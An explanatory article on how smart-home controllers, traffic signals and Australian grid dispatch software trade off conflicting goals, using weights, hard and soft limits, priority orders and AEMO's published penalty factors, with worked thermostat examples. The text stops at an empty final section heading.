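# How smart homes, traffic signals and power grids resolve conflicts between their goals

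## What the systems are asked to do and how their goals collide

Smart-home controllers, traffic signals and the software that balances a power grid are all control systems. They repeatedly measure their surroundings, compute a decision and send commands to equipment, usually without a person watching each decision. Each system serves several goals. A household wants comfort and a small electricity bill, road users want to get through a junction quickly and safely, and electricity customers want cheap, reliable power. Often one action serves every goal well enough. When none does, one goal has to give way, and which one depends on choices people made earlier, such as a limit they wrote into the software or a slider they moved on a phone.

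An *objective* is a quantity the system should minimize or maximize, such as cost or delay. A *hard limit* is a condition the controller may never break, even to improve an objective. When two objectives conflict, there is no single best solution until someone decides how to weigh them against each other.

### Inside the home

A home controller can consist of a few fixed rules. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) describes a typical set, in which the water heater runs at full power for 15 minutes whenever the tank falls below 55 °C and the car charger always runs at its maximum. Neither rule depends on the price of electricity. The usual alternative is model predictive control, in which the controller forecasts weather, prices and the household's consumption, computes the best plan for the period ahead, and recomputes it at each time step.

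*EnergyBridge* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) specifies one such controller in detail, for simulated homes in Tianjin and Berlin. Every ten minutes it reads the indoor and outdoor temperature, the electricity price, an estimate of whether anyone is at home, the state of each appliance and any request from the grid to cut consumption. It then plans an hour ahead and sets a target temperature for the air conditioner and running times for the washer, dishwasher, dryer, water heater and car charger. Commercial thermostats use much of the same information. According to a company announcement, *How eco+ is Maximizing Energy Efficiency In Over One Million Homes* (2020), ecobee's software combines how quickly a house heats and cools with the residents' habits, the weather and the price of power by time of day.

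A household robot has cameras and force sensors instead of the thermostat's thermometer, and it commands motors many times a second. Its goals also differ from the thermostat's. If it clears the table faster, it also swings its arm faster past the people sitting there.

For the thermostat, take an invented case. On a hot afternoon it can hold one of three temperatures:

| Temperature held | Electricity cost | Discomfort points |
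|---|---|---|
| 23 °C | $3.00 | 0 |
| 25 °C | $1.80 | 2 |
| 27 °C | $1.00 | 5 |

The resident would like the cost in the bottom row and the discomfort in the top one. No setting offers both.

### At the junction

A traffic signal controller operates on a timescale of seconds. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* explains that vehicle detectors and pedestrian push buttons place "calls" for a phase, the unit of timing that gives one or more movements a green light. Once a phase starts, the controller holds the green for a set minimum time. Further vehicles then extend it until there is a long enough gap in traffic or, if someone is waiting on a conflicting approach, until the green reaches a set maximum.

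Many cities add a central computer. In the Australian system SCATS, detectors send data at the end of every green period, and the computer adjusts the cycle length, each movement's share of green and the time lag between neighbouring signals, according to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*. *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*, from the Australian traffic planners' institute AITPM, describes the aim as equal saturation on conflicting approaches, which means roughly that each approach should use the same proportion of its green time.

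Reducing delay at traffic signals can conflict with safety. Transport Victoria's *FAQs and further reading* explains that a driver must wait at a red right-turn arrow, even when nothing is coming, because the junction has a high risk of crashes involving right-turners (Victoria drives on the left, so a right turn crosses the oncoming lanes). The minimum green involves the same trade-off. The Federal Highway Administration cites simulations in which delay was lowest with a minimum under 4 seconds. But its manual gives 10 to 15 seconds as typical for through traffic on major roads with speed limits above 40 mph, because a green that ends sooner than drivers expect raises the risk of rear-end collisions.

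### On the grid

Grid operators use software to calculate every few minutes how much each power plant, battery or flexible load should run. This calculation is called *dispatch*. In eastern and southern Australia, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the software every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year according to WattClarity's *Watt's Within a Dispatch Interval*. Generators submit prices and quantities, and the software ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive and selects the cheapest mix that meets demand. *Coordinating the dispatch of power across the national electricity market* describes this process and is published by AEMC, the commission that writes the market's rules.

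Each run sets a target for the output every unit should reach by the end of the interval. Between runs, a faster system called automatic generation control compares the grid's actual frequency with the desired one and adjusts the plants assigned to that duty, as AEMO's *Dispatch procedure* (2024) describes. Frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation, so it provides a continuous measure of the balance between them.

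Cost conflicts with reliability over *reserve*, the capacity that an operator holds back to correct a sudden shortage or surplus. Suppose the cheapest plant on the system can produce 100 megawatts. Running it at full output gives the lowest bill but leaves it no spare capacity if another plant fails. AEMO's software therefore schedules energy and frequency reserves in a single calculation, which may hold the cheap plant at 80 megawatts and buy the other 20 from a more expensive one. Customers then pay a little more for electricity, even when no plant fails.

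### Whose goals collide

The thermostat conflict can arise even when only one person lives in the home. Chaki, Bouguettaya and Mistry (2020), in *A Conflict Detection Framework for IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes*, give the example of someone living alone who wants both to save energy and to be comfortable. The resident is entitled to decide between the two, but has probably never worked out what a cooler room is worth in dollars.

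With a second resident, a smart home also has to handle conflicts between people's preferences. *Multi-user conflict resolution mechanisms for smart home environments* starts from a living room that has adjusted its light and temperature to one person when another walks in with different preferences. Some of the systems it reviews resolve the conflict automatically, for example by deferring to whoever arrived first or acting on the preference with the highest priority. Others suggest options and leave the residents to discuss them. Suppose one resident would pay $1.00 to avoid a discomfort point and the other $0.20. The first would choose 23 °C and the second 27 °C. Averaging their valuations to $0.60 leaves 23 °C and 25 °C tied at $3.00 each, so the system needs another rule to choose between them. Nearly every conflict at a junction is also between different people, because giving one approach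 more seconds of green takes them from another.

Some conflicts arise even though nobody disagrees. Many homes run on *trigger-action rules* ("if this happens, do that"), which residents and app makers write separately. Huang, Chaki and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes*, describe a heating application that closes the window when the air-conditioning unit comes on and a ventilation application that opens it to improve the air. Each rule is correct on its own. The consequences in the survey range from such nuisances to a sprinkler disabled during a fire. Weighing comfort against cost more accurately would not resolve the window conflict, because neither application takes the other's purpose into account.

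The remaining source of conflict is outside the house. In *demand response*, a utility uses prices or remote control to change customers' electricity use to suit the grid. ecobee advertises rewards of up to $125 for customers whose thermostats cut back at peak demand, and lets them opt out of an event at any time. In the three-temperature case, a resident who values a discomfort point at $0.50 would choose 25 °C, but 27 °C would become the better choice if the utility paid more than $0.70 for the afternoon. That resident would have chosen to give up some comfort for money, but remote control without a working opt-out removes the choice. Customers of a Colorado utility complained in 2022 when they could not change their thermostats on a hot day.

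One event can combine several of these sources of conflict. One of the households that Wu and colleagues simulate is multigenerational, with a caregiver and an older adult. A request from the grid sets the utility against this family, and may also set the price-conscious commuter against the person who suffers most from heat. For this household, the designers put the vulnerable member's comfort and hot water ahead of an aggressive response to the grid.

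### Layers of control

Designers rarely rely on one calculation to handle all of this. The lowest layer is the *interlock*, a separate device or circuit that blocks a dangerous action regardless of the main controller's commands. A traffic signal has a monitor that checks the lamps and switches the junction to flashing if two conflicting greens are lit at once. An air conditioner has a pressure switch that stops the compressor at unsafe pressures.

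The controller's own software then applies hard limits. The predictive controller in *EnergyBridge* considers only cooling targets between 22 and 28 °C, so it never sets a target of 30 °C, however high the electricity price. The minimum green time is also a hard limit. Within these limits, fixed rules may decide some cases outright, as with the 55 °C water heater, or a *priority order* may rank the goals, so that a lower goal is used only to choose between options that are equally good on every higher goal. An optimiser then searches the remaining options for the one with the best value of the objectives.

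A person can usually overrule the optimiser, which is called an *override*. Examples range from a resident opting out of a utility event to AEMO's control-room staff building extra constraints by hand. An override seldom disables the interlock. For example, turning the thermostat down to 10 °C does not disable the pressure switch.

A controller may be unable to meet all of its hard limits at once. AEMO's *Dispatch information* acknowledges that this happens in dispatch and that it would be unacceptable for the calculation to then produce no answer. The remedy is the *soft limit*, which the controller may break at a stated *penalty price*, a cost added within the calculation for each unit of violation. AEMO sets these prices to control which limits are broken first.

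Wu and colleagues use a blunter version, with a single multiplier of 100 for unsafe temperatures, missed appliance deadlines and an undercharged car, and multipliers below 0.5 for the ordinary goals. All three violations therefore count for far more than the electricity bill. The shared multiplier does much less to settle conflicts among the three, so the outcome then depends on the units in which the designers measured each violation.

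### One afternoon, several answers

The simplest way to combine two objectives is a *weight*, a number that converts one into units of the other so that they can be added. At $0.50 per discomfort point, 23 °C scores $3.00, 25 °C scores $1.80 plus $1.00, and 27 °C scores $1.00 plus $2.50. The lowest total is $2.80, and the thermostat holds 25 °C. Other weights and other methods give other results from the same three options:

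| Method | Temperature chosen |
|---|---|
| Weight of $0.20 per discomfort point | 27 °C |
| Weight of $0.50 per discomfort point | 25 °C |
| Weight of $1.00 per discomfort point | 23 °C |
| Priority order, comfort first | 23 °C |
| Priority order, cost first | 27 °C |
| Discomfort at most 2, then cheapest | 25 °C |

The middle setting is best for any weight between about $0.27 and $0.60, so a resident doesn't need to know the exact figure. If comfort comes first in a priority order, the thermostat would hold 23 °C even if the afternoon cost $30. The limit of 2 points gives 25 °C only if it is firm. With a soft limit and a penalty of 10 cents per excess point, the result is 27 °C at $1.30.

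Efficiency cannot decide between these answers. All three temperatures lie on the *trade-off curve*, the set of options in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. An option that cost $3.20 and still left one point of discomfort would be off the curve, and everyone could agree to discard it in favour of 23 °C. Among the three that remain, choosing a method and a number means deciding how much one person's comfort is worth, and that is a value judgement whether or not anyone noticed making it. So is the scoring. If the designer had given 27 °C three discomfort points in place of five, the $0.50 weight would have selected it, and for a frail resident even five may be far too few. (Weights and rankings also differ in which options they can ever select, which is a question for proof.)

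Working systems contain the same judgements. Two controllers in *EnergyBridge* each find the best answer to the problem their designers set. On ordinary steps, the predictive controller weights cost at 0.30, discomfort at 0.45 and strain on the grid at 0.25; during a grid event, these weights become 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. The other controller's objective for setting the air conditioner has no comfort term and multiplies the energy used for cooling during an event by 10,000.

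The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) warns traffic engineers against entering the data, pressing the optimise button and passing on the resulting timings. Those timings largely reflect the priorities built into the model, generally some version of minimising vehicle delay. Vehicle delay counts a full bus the same as a car with one person in it and leaves out people waiting to cross. The manual advises engineers to identify the users and rank them for each place and time of day before choosing any timings. Pedestrians might rank highest in a city centre, and through traffic might rank highest on a suburban main road at rush hour.

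Several kinds of evidence help show how such choices turn out. Mathematical proofs establish what a method can and cannot select. Published operating rules give the limits and prices that grid and road authorities have committed to, though equipment in the field may behave differently. Program analysis can find conflicts between home automation rules before they run. Laboratory tests and simulations measure a controller under conditions that researchers chose, but field trials are needed to observe how residents and drivers respond. Surveys record what people say they would accept, which may differ from what they tolerate in practice. Case reports cover failures too rare to study in trials, but a single blackout is not enough to estimate how often blackouts occur.

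## What the mathematics says about weights, rankings and limits

The thermostat case compared several methods on one afternoon with three options. Mathematics can settle something more general: which options each method is able to select, whatever numbers people put into it. Let C(x) stand for the electricity cost of an option x in dollars and D(x) for its discomfort in points, and suppose that every option already satisfies the hard limits on safety. The main methods are then:

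| Method | Formula | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | minimise C(x) + w·D(x) | the weight w |
| Limit | minimise C(x) subject to D(x) ≤ L | the limit L |
| Priority order, comfort first | minimise D(x), then minimise C(x) among the options with the lowest D | the order |
| Penalty on a soft limit | minimise C(x) + p·max(0, D(x) − L) | the limit L and the penalty price p |

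Each additional objective adds a term to the weighted sum and a step to the priority order, and limits apply to every objective but one.

### Compromises that no weight selects

Minimizing a weighted sum with positive weights always selects an option on the trade-off curve. Any option off the curve has a higher weighted total than some other option that is at least as good on both objectives and better on one.

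The converse is false. Raise the cost of holding 25 °C from $1.80 to $2.60 and leave the other two options alone:

| Temperature held | Electricity cost | Discomfort points |
|---|---|---|
| 23 °C | $3.00 | 0 |
| 25 °C | $2.60 | 2 |
| 27 °C | $1.00 | 5 |

The middle option, 25 °C, is still on the curve, since it is cheaper than 23 °C and more comfortable than 27 °C. It beats 23 °C when 2.60 + 2w is less than 3.00, which requires a weight below $0.20. It beats 27 °C when 2.60 + 2w is less than 1.00 + 5w, which requires a weight above about $0.53. No weight meets both conditions, so as the weight rises from zero, the thermostat jumps from 27 °C to 23 °C at $0.40 without ever selecting 25 °C. A limit of 2 points rules out 27 °C and selects 25 °C as the cheaper of the remaining two.

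A graph of cost against discomfort shows why. The straight line from the 23 °C option to the 27 °C option passes through $2.20 at 2 points of discomfort. If the middle option costs $1.80, it lies below that line and some weight selects it, but at $2.60 it lies above the line and no weight does. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states the general result that no linear weighting favours an option in a concave stretch of the trade-off curve, where the curve bulges away from the ideal corner of low cost and low discomfort.

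Boyd and Vandenberghe note in their lecture slides *Convex optimization problems* that varying the weights reaches almost every point on the trade-off curve when the problem is convex. Roughly, a problem is convex if people can blend any two options and the blend is never worse on any objective than the average of the two. Deciding how many megawatts a plant should produce can often have this form, but deciding whether to start the plant does not, because there is no option between starting it and leaving it off. The same is true of deciding whether to run a washing machine now or tonight.

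The gap matters because engineers often use weights to draw the curve. They minimise the weighted sum for one set of weights after another and plot the results. Das and Dennis (1997) call this technique standard in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*. Someone who used it for the $2.60 thermostat would see only 23 °C and 27 °C, and could reasonably conclude there was no compromise to offer the resident.

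A limit, by contrast, can select any option on the curve if it is set at that option's own discomfort. A cheaper option within the limit would cause no more discomfort, so the original option could not have been on the curve.

A smaller defect of limits is that they do not settle ties. Suppose that, at the original prices, cooling the house early also costs $1.80 but causes only 1 point of discomfort. Under a limit of 2 points, this plan and the 25 °C setting tie for cheapest, so the software may return either one, even though early cooling is better. *Characterizations of efficient sets by constrained objectives* (1985) states that optimising under limits does not always give an efficient solution, and uses priority orders for that reason. Here, the software only needs to break ties in cost by choosing the plan with less discomfort.

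### The price inside a limit

In a convex problem, a limit and a weight are two ways of writing the same decision. Suppose the thermostat can hold any temperature, and the lowest possible cost for d points of discomfort is

C(d) = 3 − (11/15)d + (1/15)d².

This curve passes through all three of the original options. With a limit of 2 points, the thermostat settles at d = 2 and the afternoon costs $1.80. The curve's slope there is −7/15, so loosening the limit slightly would save about 47 cents per point, a rate called the *shadow price* of the limit. If we drop the limit and use 7/15 as the weight on discomfort instead, the weighted sum is lowest where the money saved by a little more discomfort equals the increase in weighted discomfort, which is again at d = 2.

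*Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* gives the geometric reason. In a convex problem, the graph of the lowest achievable cost against the level of the limit never dips below its tangent at any point. The slope of that tangent gives a weight under which no other point on the graph scores better. The $2.60 option has no such line beneath it. Even convex problems need a side condition, and a common one in Boyd and Vandenberghe is that at least one option must satisfy the limits with room to spare.

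The weight and the limit give the same result only for the afternoon on which someone matched them. If the price of electricity doubles, the limit still holds discomfort at 2 points, and the bill rises from $1.80 to $3.60. With the old weight of 47 cents, discomfort rises to 3.75 points and the bill to about $2.38. A limit therefore keeps discomfort fixed whatever the household has to pay, while a weight, which fixes the price of comfort, lets discomfort rise when electricity becomes more expensive. The limit is safer for a frail resident in a heatwave, but a healthy household that is short of money may well prefer the weight.

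### How large a penalty must be

Suppose the 2-point discomfort limit on the smooth curve is soft, so the thermostat can exceed it for a penalty on each extra point. Exceeding the limit initially saves 47 cents per point, and the savings per point shrink as discomfort rises. A penalty of 50 cents per point therefore keeps discomfort at 2 points, just as a hard limit would. With a penalty of 30 cents per point, discomfort rises to 3.25 points.

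In *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, Burke (1991) proves the general rule and traces the idea to papers by Eremin and Zangwill in the 1960s. In a convex problem whose limit has a shadow price, any penalty weight above that price gives exactly the same solutions as the hard limit. If several limits share one penalty weight, it must exceed their largest shadow price.

A penalty is easier to set than a weight in one respect, because it only has to be high enough, while a weight can also be too high. A penalty can also select a compromise that no weight could. In the $2.60 case, 27 °C breaks the limit by 3 points and scores 1.00 + 3p, where p is the penalty per point. Once p exceeds about 53 cents, 25 °C has the lowest score, at $2.60 compared with $3.00 for 23 °C. The weight failed because it also applied to the first two points, so any weight high enough to rule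 out 27 °C gave 25 °C a higher score than 23 °C.

The same case shows that the shadow price can mislead when there are few options. Loosening the limit from 2 points to 3 saves nothing, because no option has 3 points of discomfort, so the shadow price appears to be zero. But loosening it to 5 saves $1.60, or 53 cents per point, and the penalty has to exceed that. Burke handles such cases with a condition called calmness, which compares the penalty with the saving per unit of violation, but only for options near the solution. For the thermostat, the comparison has to extend as far as 27 °C.

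Shadow prices also change. When the price of electricity doubles, so does the shadow price of the 2-point limit, to 93 cents. With the same settings, a 60-cent penalty that enforced the limit before the increase now lets discomfort reach 3.25 points. The designer therefore needs a penalty above the highest shadow price that will ever occur. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, proposed a procedure for finding such a penalty. According to Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023), in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming*, the procedure requires a list of every combination of limits that could bind at once, and Kerrigan and Maciejowski themselves considered it computationally intensive.

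*An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* confirms that a limit may not hold if the penalty for breaking it is too small, but it also gives an example in which a large penalty does harm.

No penalty can enforce a limit that is physically impossible to meet, as when a house has already overheated during a power cut. In such cases, a very high penalty acts as a priority order. Falsone and colleagues prove that, for controllers with linear limits and a quadratic cost, as the penalty grows, the controller minimizes the total violation first and the cost second.

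There are several ways to count violations. If they are simply added up, one hour at 4 degrees over the limit counts the same as four hours at 1 degree over. An older method brings the system back within its limits as early as possible, even if violations are large in the meantime. Other designers square each violation, so that a severe hour counts for more than several mild ones. But a squared penalty is almost zero for tiny violations, so it never quite holds the limit. At $10 per squared point, for example, the smooth thermostat settles at about 2.02 points. The proofs don't establish which method is best for an elderly resident, though a doctor might have a view.

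### When weights can reproduce a ranking

*Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling* (Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues, 2001) illustrates how strict a priority order is with two lists of violations, most important first. The list (0.10, 0.01, 10,000) ranks ahead of (0.10, 0.011, 0) because the first entries are equal and its second entry is smaller by 0.001, even though its third is larger by 10,000.

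Software can follow a ranking directly by solving one problem per goal, in order, and using each result as a limit on the next problem. *Designing model predictive controllers with prioritised constraints and objectives* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2002) shows that each of these problems is convex for a class of predictive controllers. *Prioritised objectives for model predictive control of building heating systems* (O'Dwyer, De Tommasi and colleagues, 2017) applies a ranking to energy and comfort in a simulated building, removing the need for weights to balance the two goals.

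A weighted sum can always match a ranking of goals if the list of options is finite, but it may not otherwise. In the original thermostat case, any weight above $0.60 per point gives the same answer as putting comfort first. A designer can divide the largest difference in cost by the smallest difference in discomfort to find a safe weight without solving the problem first. Here that is $2.00 divided by 2 points, or $1.00 per point, which is well above $0.60.

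This guarantee disappears when discomfort can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose the lowest cost for d points is 3 − √d. The first sliver of discomfort then saves money at an unlimited rate, and the weighted sum is lowest at d = 1/(4w²). A larger weight brings that closer to zero but never reaches it, even though the problem is convex. Only the ranking delivers zero discomfort. (Zero is the lowest discomfort possible, so no option satisfies a limit of zero with room to spare, and the side condition on shadow prices fails.)

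Vada and colleagues studied controllers that have to break some of their limits and should break the least important ones first. For linear controllers of this kind, there is a single set of weights that reproduces the ranking of limits in every state from which the system can recover. They warn that choosing such weights by hand is not straightforward, "if possible at all", and use an algorithm that divides the possible states into regions and works out the conditions the weights must meet in each region.

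Their test case was a simulated oil-refinery column that separates gasoline from diesel. The engineers ranked its product-quality limits on the assumption that gasoline is worth more than diesel. With a ranking, they didn't have to state how much more, but they still had to compare the two.

Vamplew and colleagues appear to contradict this result when they write that no single number can represent a priority order, but both claims are true because they concern different tasks. A single score that ranked every conceivable pair of discomfort and cost would need a separate interval of scores for each level of discomfort, with room inside it for all the costs. No such score exists, because a continuous scale has more levels of discomfort than the number line has room for non-overlapping intervals. Vada and colleagues only need weights that give the best score to the right option among those a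 linear controller actually faces.

A weight can also protect part of a ranking. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on training AI agents that search for information, combines a score for the final answer, between 0 and 1, with a bonus for finding useful material along the way. The bonus has a weight of 0.25 and can add at most 0.25, so a fully correct answer always ranks above a fully wrong one. The bonus can still reverse the order of answers with closer scores. For example, an answer that scores 0.5 with the full bonus reaches 0.75 and ranks above one that scores 0.7 with no bonus.

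### Decisions over time

So far each afternoon has stood alone. Real controllers act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which they take the next one: cooling the house at noon leaves less to do at three. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the controller observes the current state and takes an action, which earns a numerical reward and leads, with some probability, to a new state. In a *constrained* decision process, the controller also has to keep the expected total of something else, such as discomfort, below a limit:

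maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[d₁ + d₂ + …] ≤ L,

where r is the reward at each step, d is the discomfort, and E denotes the average over chance.

Limits on averages allow new compromises. Instead of holding 25 °C every day at a cost of $2.60, the thermostat could hold 23 °C on three afternoons out of five and 27 °C on the other two. Discomfort would average 2 points and cost would average $2.20, a saving of 40 cents. Mixing the two settings replaces the concave stretch of the curve with a straight line, so the limit again has a clear shadow price of $0.40 per point.

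Yet a weight of $0.40 does not reproduce the solution, because at that weight 23 °C and 27 °C both score $3.00, and so does every mixture of them, including 27 °C every day. Only the limit selects three days at 23 °C and two at 27 °C. It also allows 5 points of discomfort on two afternoons in five. A resident who can bear 2 points every day but never 5 needs a limit on each afternoon, and then 25 °C is the best choice.

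These cases bear on a dispute about *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns by trial and error to increase its reward. In the 2021 paper "Reward is Enough", Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also preferred a general method to separate methods for special cases such as multiple objectives.

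Vamplew and colleagues reply that methods for lists of rewards are the more general ones, because a single reward is a list with one entry. They also object that weighted combinations miss some compromises and that no single number can represent a ranking.

The missed compromise is the weaker of these two objections because it applies to fixed linear weights, not to single scores in general. The penalty formula is a nonlinear single score, and it selects the $2.60 compromise. If the limit covers a whole afternoon, the controller also needs a running total of the resident's discomfort, which designers can add to the state.

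The objection about rankings is harder to answer. Any controller that maximises an expected score will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome in return for a better one the rest of the time, but a controller that strictly ranks comfort first will not accept any added chance of discomfort in return for savings. It would turn down $1,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a single discomfort point. Supporters of a single reward can fairly respond that hardly anyone wants this from a thermostat. People who cross a road to save a minute already trade a tiny risk for convenience, and a very large weight may describe what they want better than a strict ranking does.

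Vamplew and colleagues also make the more practical argument that a controller that records each objective separately can learn good behaviour for many possible weights at once. If a baby arrives and the household starts to care more about a steady temperature, such a controller can adapt almost immediately. A controller trained only on the combined score has to learn again, because it has no record of what each objective contributed.

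### Several people and one temperature

Three residents want 21, 21 and 25 °C in the same room. If T is the temperature held and each resident's complaint is the distance in degrees from their own preference, three standard rules give three results:

| Rule | Temperature | Total of complaints | Largest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares: minimise the sum of squared complaints | 22.3 °C | 5.3 | 2.7 |
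| Least total distance: minimise the sum of complaints | 21 °C | 4 | 4 |
| Smallest worst complaint: minimise the largest one | 23 °C | 6 | 2 |

Consider three residents, two of whom want the same temperature. Least squares gives the average of the three preferences. Minimising the total distance from the preferences gives the middle one, so the two who agree get exactly what they want, even if the third wants 30 °C. Minimising the worst complaint gives the third resident as much influence as the other two together.

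The rules also differ in how they reward exaggeration. With least squares, the third resident can claim to want 33 °C and get exactly 25 °C. With the smallest worst complaint, a claim of 29 °C is enough. With least total distance, exaggerating gains nothing, because the middle preference stays at 21 °C however extreme the third request is. This is an advantage in a home where people enter their own preferences, but the same feature lets the majority ignore the third resident.

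John Nash proposed another approach in 1950, which treats the choice as a bargain. It maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose each resident's satisfaction is 5 minus their complaint, and all three get zero without an agreement because the air conditioner stays off. For temperatures between 21 and 25 °C, the product is (26 − T)²(T − 20), which is largest at 22 °C.

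The outcome depends heavily on the fallback. If the thermostat stays at 25 °C unless everyone agrees to change it, the room will stay at 25 °C, because that is the third resident's ideal temperature and any change would leave them worse off. The designer who chose the factory setting has then decided the temperature, perhaps without realising that there was anything to bargain over.

All of these rules except Nash's require comparing one person's discomfort with another's. Suppose the third resident has a medical condition that makes each degree away from their preferred temperature twice as bad for them. Counting their complaint double moves the worst-complaint result from 23 to 23.7 °C. It also makes every temperature from 21 to 25 °C equally good on total distance. Nash's rule still gives 22 °C, because doubling the third resident's satisfaction doubles the product at every temperature.

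Nash's rule can therefore be used when nobody can measure discomfort on a common scale. For the same reason, it gives no extra consideration to a resident who suffers ten times as much as another. In a household with a vulnerable member, this is a strong reason to use a rule that compares residents' discomfort, even if only roughly.

Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as discomfort, so money is not a common scale for comparing people's discomfort. Of the two residents who valued a discomfort point at $1.00 and $0.20, the first may suffer more or may simply have more money, and their choices alone cannot show which. A controller that adds up willingness to pay will tend to cool the room for the richer resident, and a grid that does the same will tend to keep the power on in richer districts.

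In ordinary games, where each player has one payoff, there is always at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an equilibrium may not exist when each player has several objectives. Neighbouring homes with separate controllers that each balance cost against comfort might therefore have no stable arrangement, even if every controller works as designed.

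### Where the theory stops

None of these results supplies a weight, a ranking, a limit or a fallback, but the mathematics can convert one kind of answer into another and show where two answers conflict. A family that sets a limit of 2 points on the smooth thermostat pays 47 cents for the last point of comfort. If the same family says a point is worth at most 20 cents, either the limit is too strict or the 20 cents is too low. The family has to decide which, and a week at 26 °C may help it more than either number.

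## Published grid rules: what dispatch software gives up first

Grid operators have to write down their penalty prices. In eastern and southern Australia, the market rules require AEMO to have a procedure for relaxing limits when dispatch cannot meet them all. AEMO must consult the companies registered in the market when it develops the procedure, and report to them when it relaxes a limit. The resulting documents use numbers to set out the order in which the software relaxes limits.

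### One calculation with two kinds of cost

Dispatch in this market is a linear program, an optimisation in which the cost and every limit are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. AEMO's *Constraint Relaxation Procedure* (2017) gives the quantity that the software minimises, which has two parts:

total cost = Σ (offer price × output) + Σ (factor × market price cap × megawatts of violation)

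The first sum covers the offers that the software accepts, and the second covers the limits it breaks. The factor depends on the type of limit. The market price cap is the highest price allowed in the wholesale market. The AEMC adjusts it for inflation each year and set it at A$23,200 per megawatt-hour from 1 July 2026.

Almost every factor is above 1, so breaking a limit by one megawatt costs more than buying a megawatt at the highest price any generator may charge. With a lower factor, the software could break a limit rather than accept an expensive offer from a plant that could help.

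AEMO illustrates the calculation with two regions that each need 300 megawatts. A plant in Region 1 offers 600 megawatts at $50 per megawatt-hour, and a plant in Region 2 offers 100 megawatts at $60. The line between them has a limit of 150 megawatts. Region 2 can therefore get only 250 megawatts without breaking a limit, 50 fewer than it needs. At the price cap of 2017, which was $14,200, the software has these options:

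| Limit broken by 50 MW | Factor | Penalty per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal limit of the line | 30 | $21.3 million |
| Supply to customers in Region 2 | 150 | $106.5 million |
| Maximum output of the Region 2 plant | 370 | $262.7 million |

The software overloads the line to 200 megawatts, and all customers keep their power. The accepted offers cost only $31,000 per hour, so they barely affect which limit the software violates.

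### The published order

AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) assigns factors to 50 types of constraint. The table below lists the main ones, starting with the one the software gives up first. The last column applies the 2026–27 price cap.

| Limit | Factor | Penalty for 1 MW, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on trade between regions | 2 | $46,400 |
| Five-minute reserve | 4 | $92,800 |
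| 60-second reserve | 6 | $139,200 |
| Six-second reserve | 8 | $185,600 |
| One-second reserve | 9 | $208,800 |
| Regulation reserve | 10 | $232,000 |
| Secure thermal limits | 30 | $696,000 |
| Secure stability limits | 35 | $812,000 |
| Supply to customers | 150 | $3,480,000 |
| Satisfactory network limits | 360 | $8,352,000 |
| A plant's available output | 370 | $8,584,000 |
| A plant's speed of change | 1,155 | $26,796,000 |

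AEMO can use the limit at the top to restrict power flowing from a high-priced region to a low-priced one, because the market pays more for that power than it collects. AEMO ranks this limit below every reserve because reserves keep the system secure, while the limit only protects the market outcome.

The software gives up reserves next, starting with the slower ones. Regulation reserve corrects ordinary variations in demand, and the other reserves respond after a large plant or load suddenly disconnects. If the software gives up 20 megawatts of five-minute reserve and no plant fails in that interval, customers notice nothing.

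Secure network limits leave room for a sudden failure. For example, a line that could carry 200 megawatts may have a secure limit of 150 because it would have to take on part of a neighbouring line's flow if that line failed. AEMO relaxes thermal limits before stability limits because equipment can usually exceed a thermal limit for well over five minutes. By then, the software has run again and may have found a remedy. Problems with voltage or oscillations can develop faster.

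Ranking customers' supply above the secure limits means risking a large blackout to avoid a certain small one. Suppose respecting a secure limit would mean disconnecting 50 megawatts of customers, while breaking it would risk a failure that disconnects 2,000 megawatts. If the chance of that failure is below 2.5%, breaking the limit gives the smaller expected loss. The software does not make this comparison. It applies the same factor whether the risk is 1% or 10%, so operators who think the danger has risen must change the limit or the factor themselves.

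Satisfactory limits rank above supplying customers because they protect the equipment, so AEMO would disconnect customers to stay within them. Some people would lose power, but a damaged transformer could leave many more without it for much longer.

The highest penalty factors mostly reflect physical limits rather than choices about what to sacrifice. If a plant can raise its output by only 3 megawatts a minute, the software cannot make it go faster. A very high penalty keeps the software from relying on power that will not arrive.

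### Why $3.48 million is not the value of a megawatt

At the 2026–27 price cap, the penalty for failing to supply one megawatt is 150 × $23,200 = $3.48 million per hour, or $290,000 for a five-minute interval. AEMO uses the penalty to rank limits, not to estimate what the power is worth to the people who lose it, even though the market price cap used to be called the "value of lost load".

The penalty depends on the cap. On 30 June 2026, with the cap at $20,300, it was $3.045 million. The next day it rose by 14% with the cap, although people's need for electricity had not changed. Every other penalty rose in the same proportion, so the order stayed the same. AEMO also applies the factor of 150 to one megawatt of excess generation, which does not leave anyone without power.

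If AEMO multiplied every factor above 1 by ten, the software would still give up the same limits in nearly every case. A real valuation is different, because if customers valued a megawatt-hour ten times as highly, it would be worth building far more spare capacity to protect them. Estimates of that value come from customer surveys, not from the dispatch schedule.

The order is still an ethical choice. AEMO has decided to give up reserves and secure limits before cutting customers' power, and to cut their power before letting the network suffer damage. The schedule treats a region's customers as one quantity, so a megawatt for a hospital has the same penalty as a megawatt for swimming-pool pumps. Which streets lose power is a separate decision, and it mattered a great deal in the Texas blackout of 2021.

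### When small penalties add up

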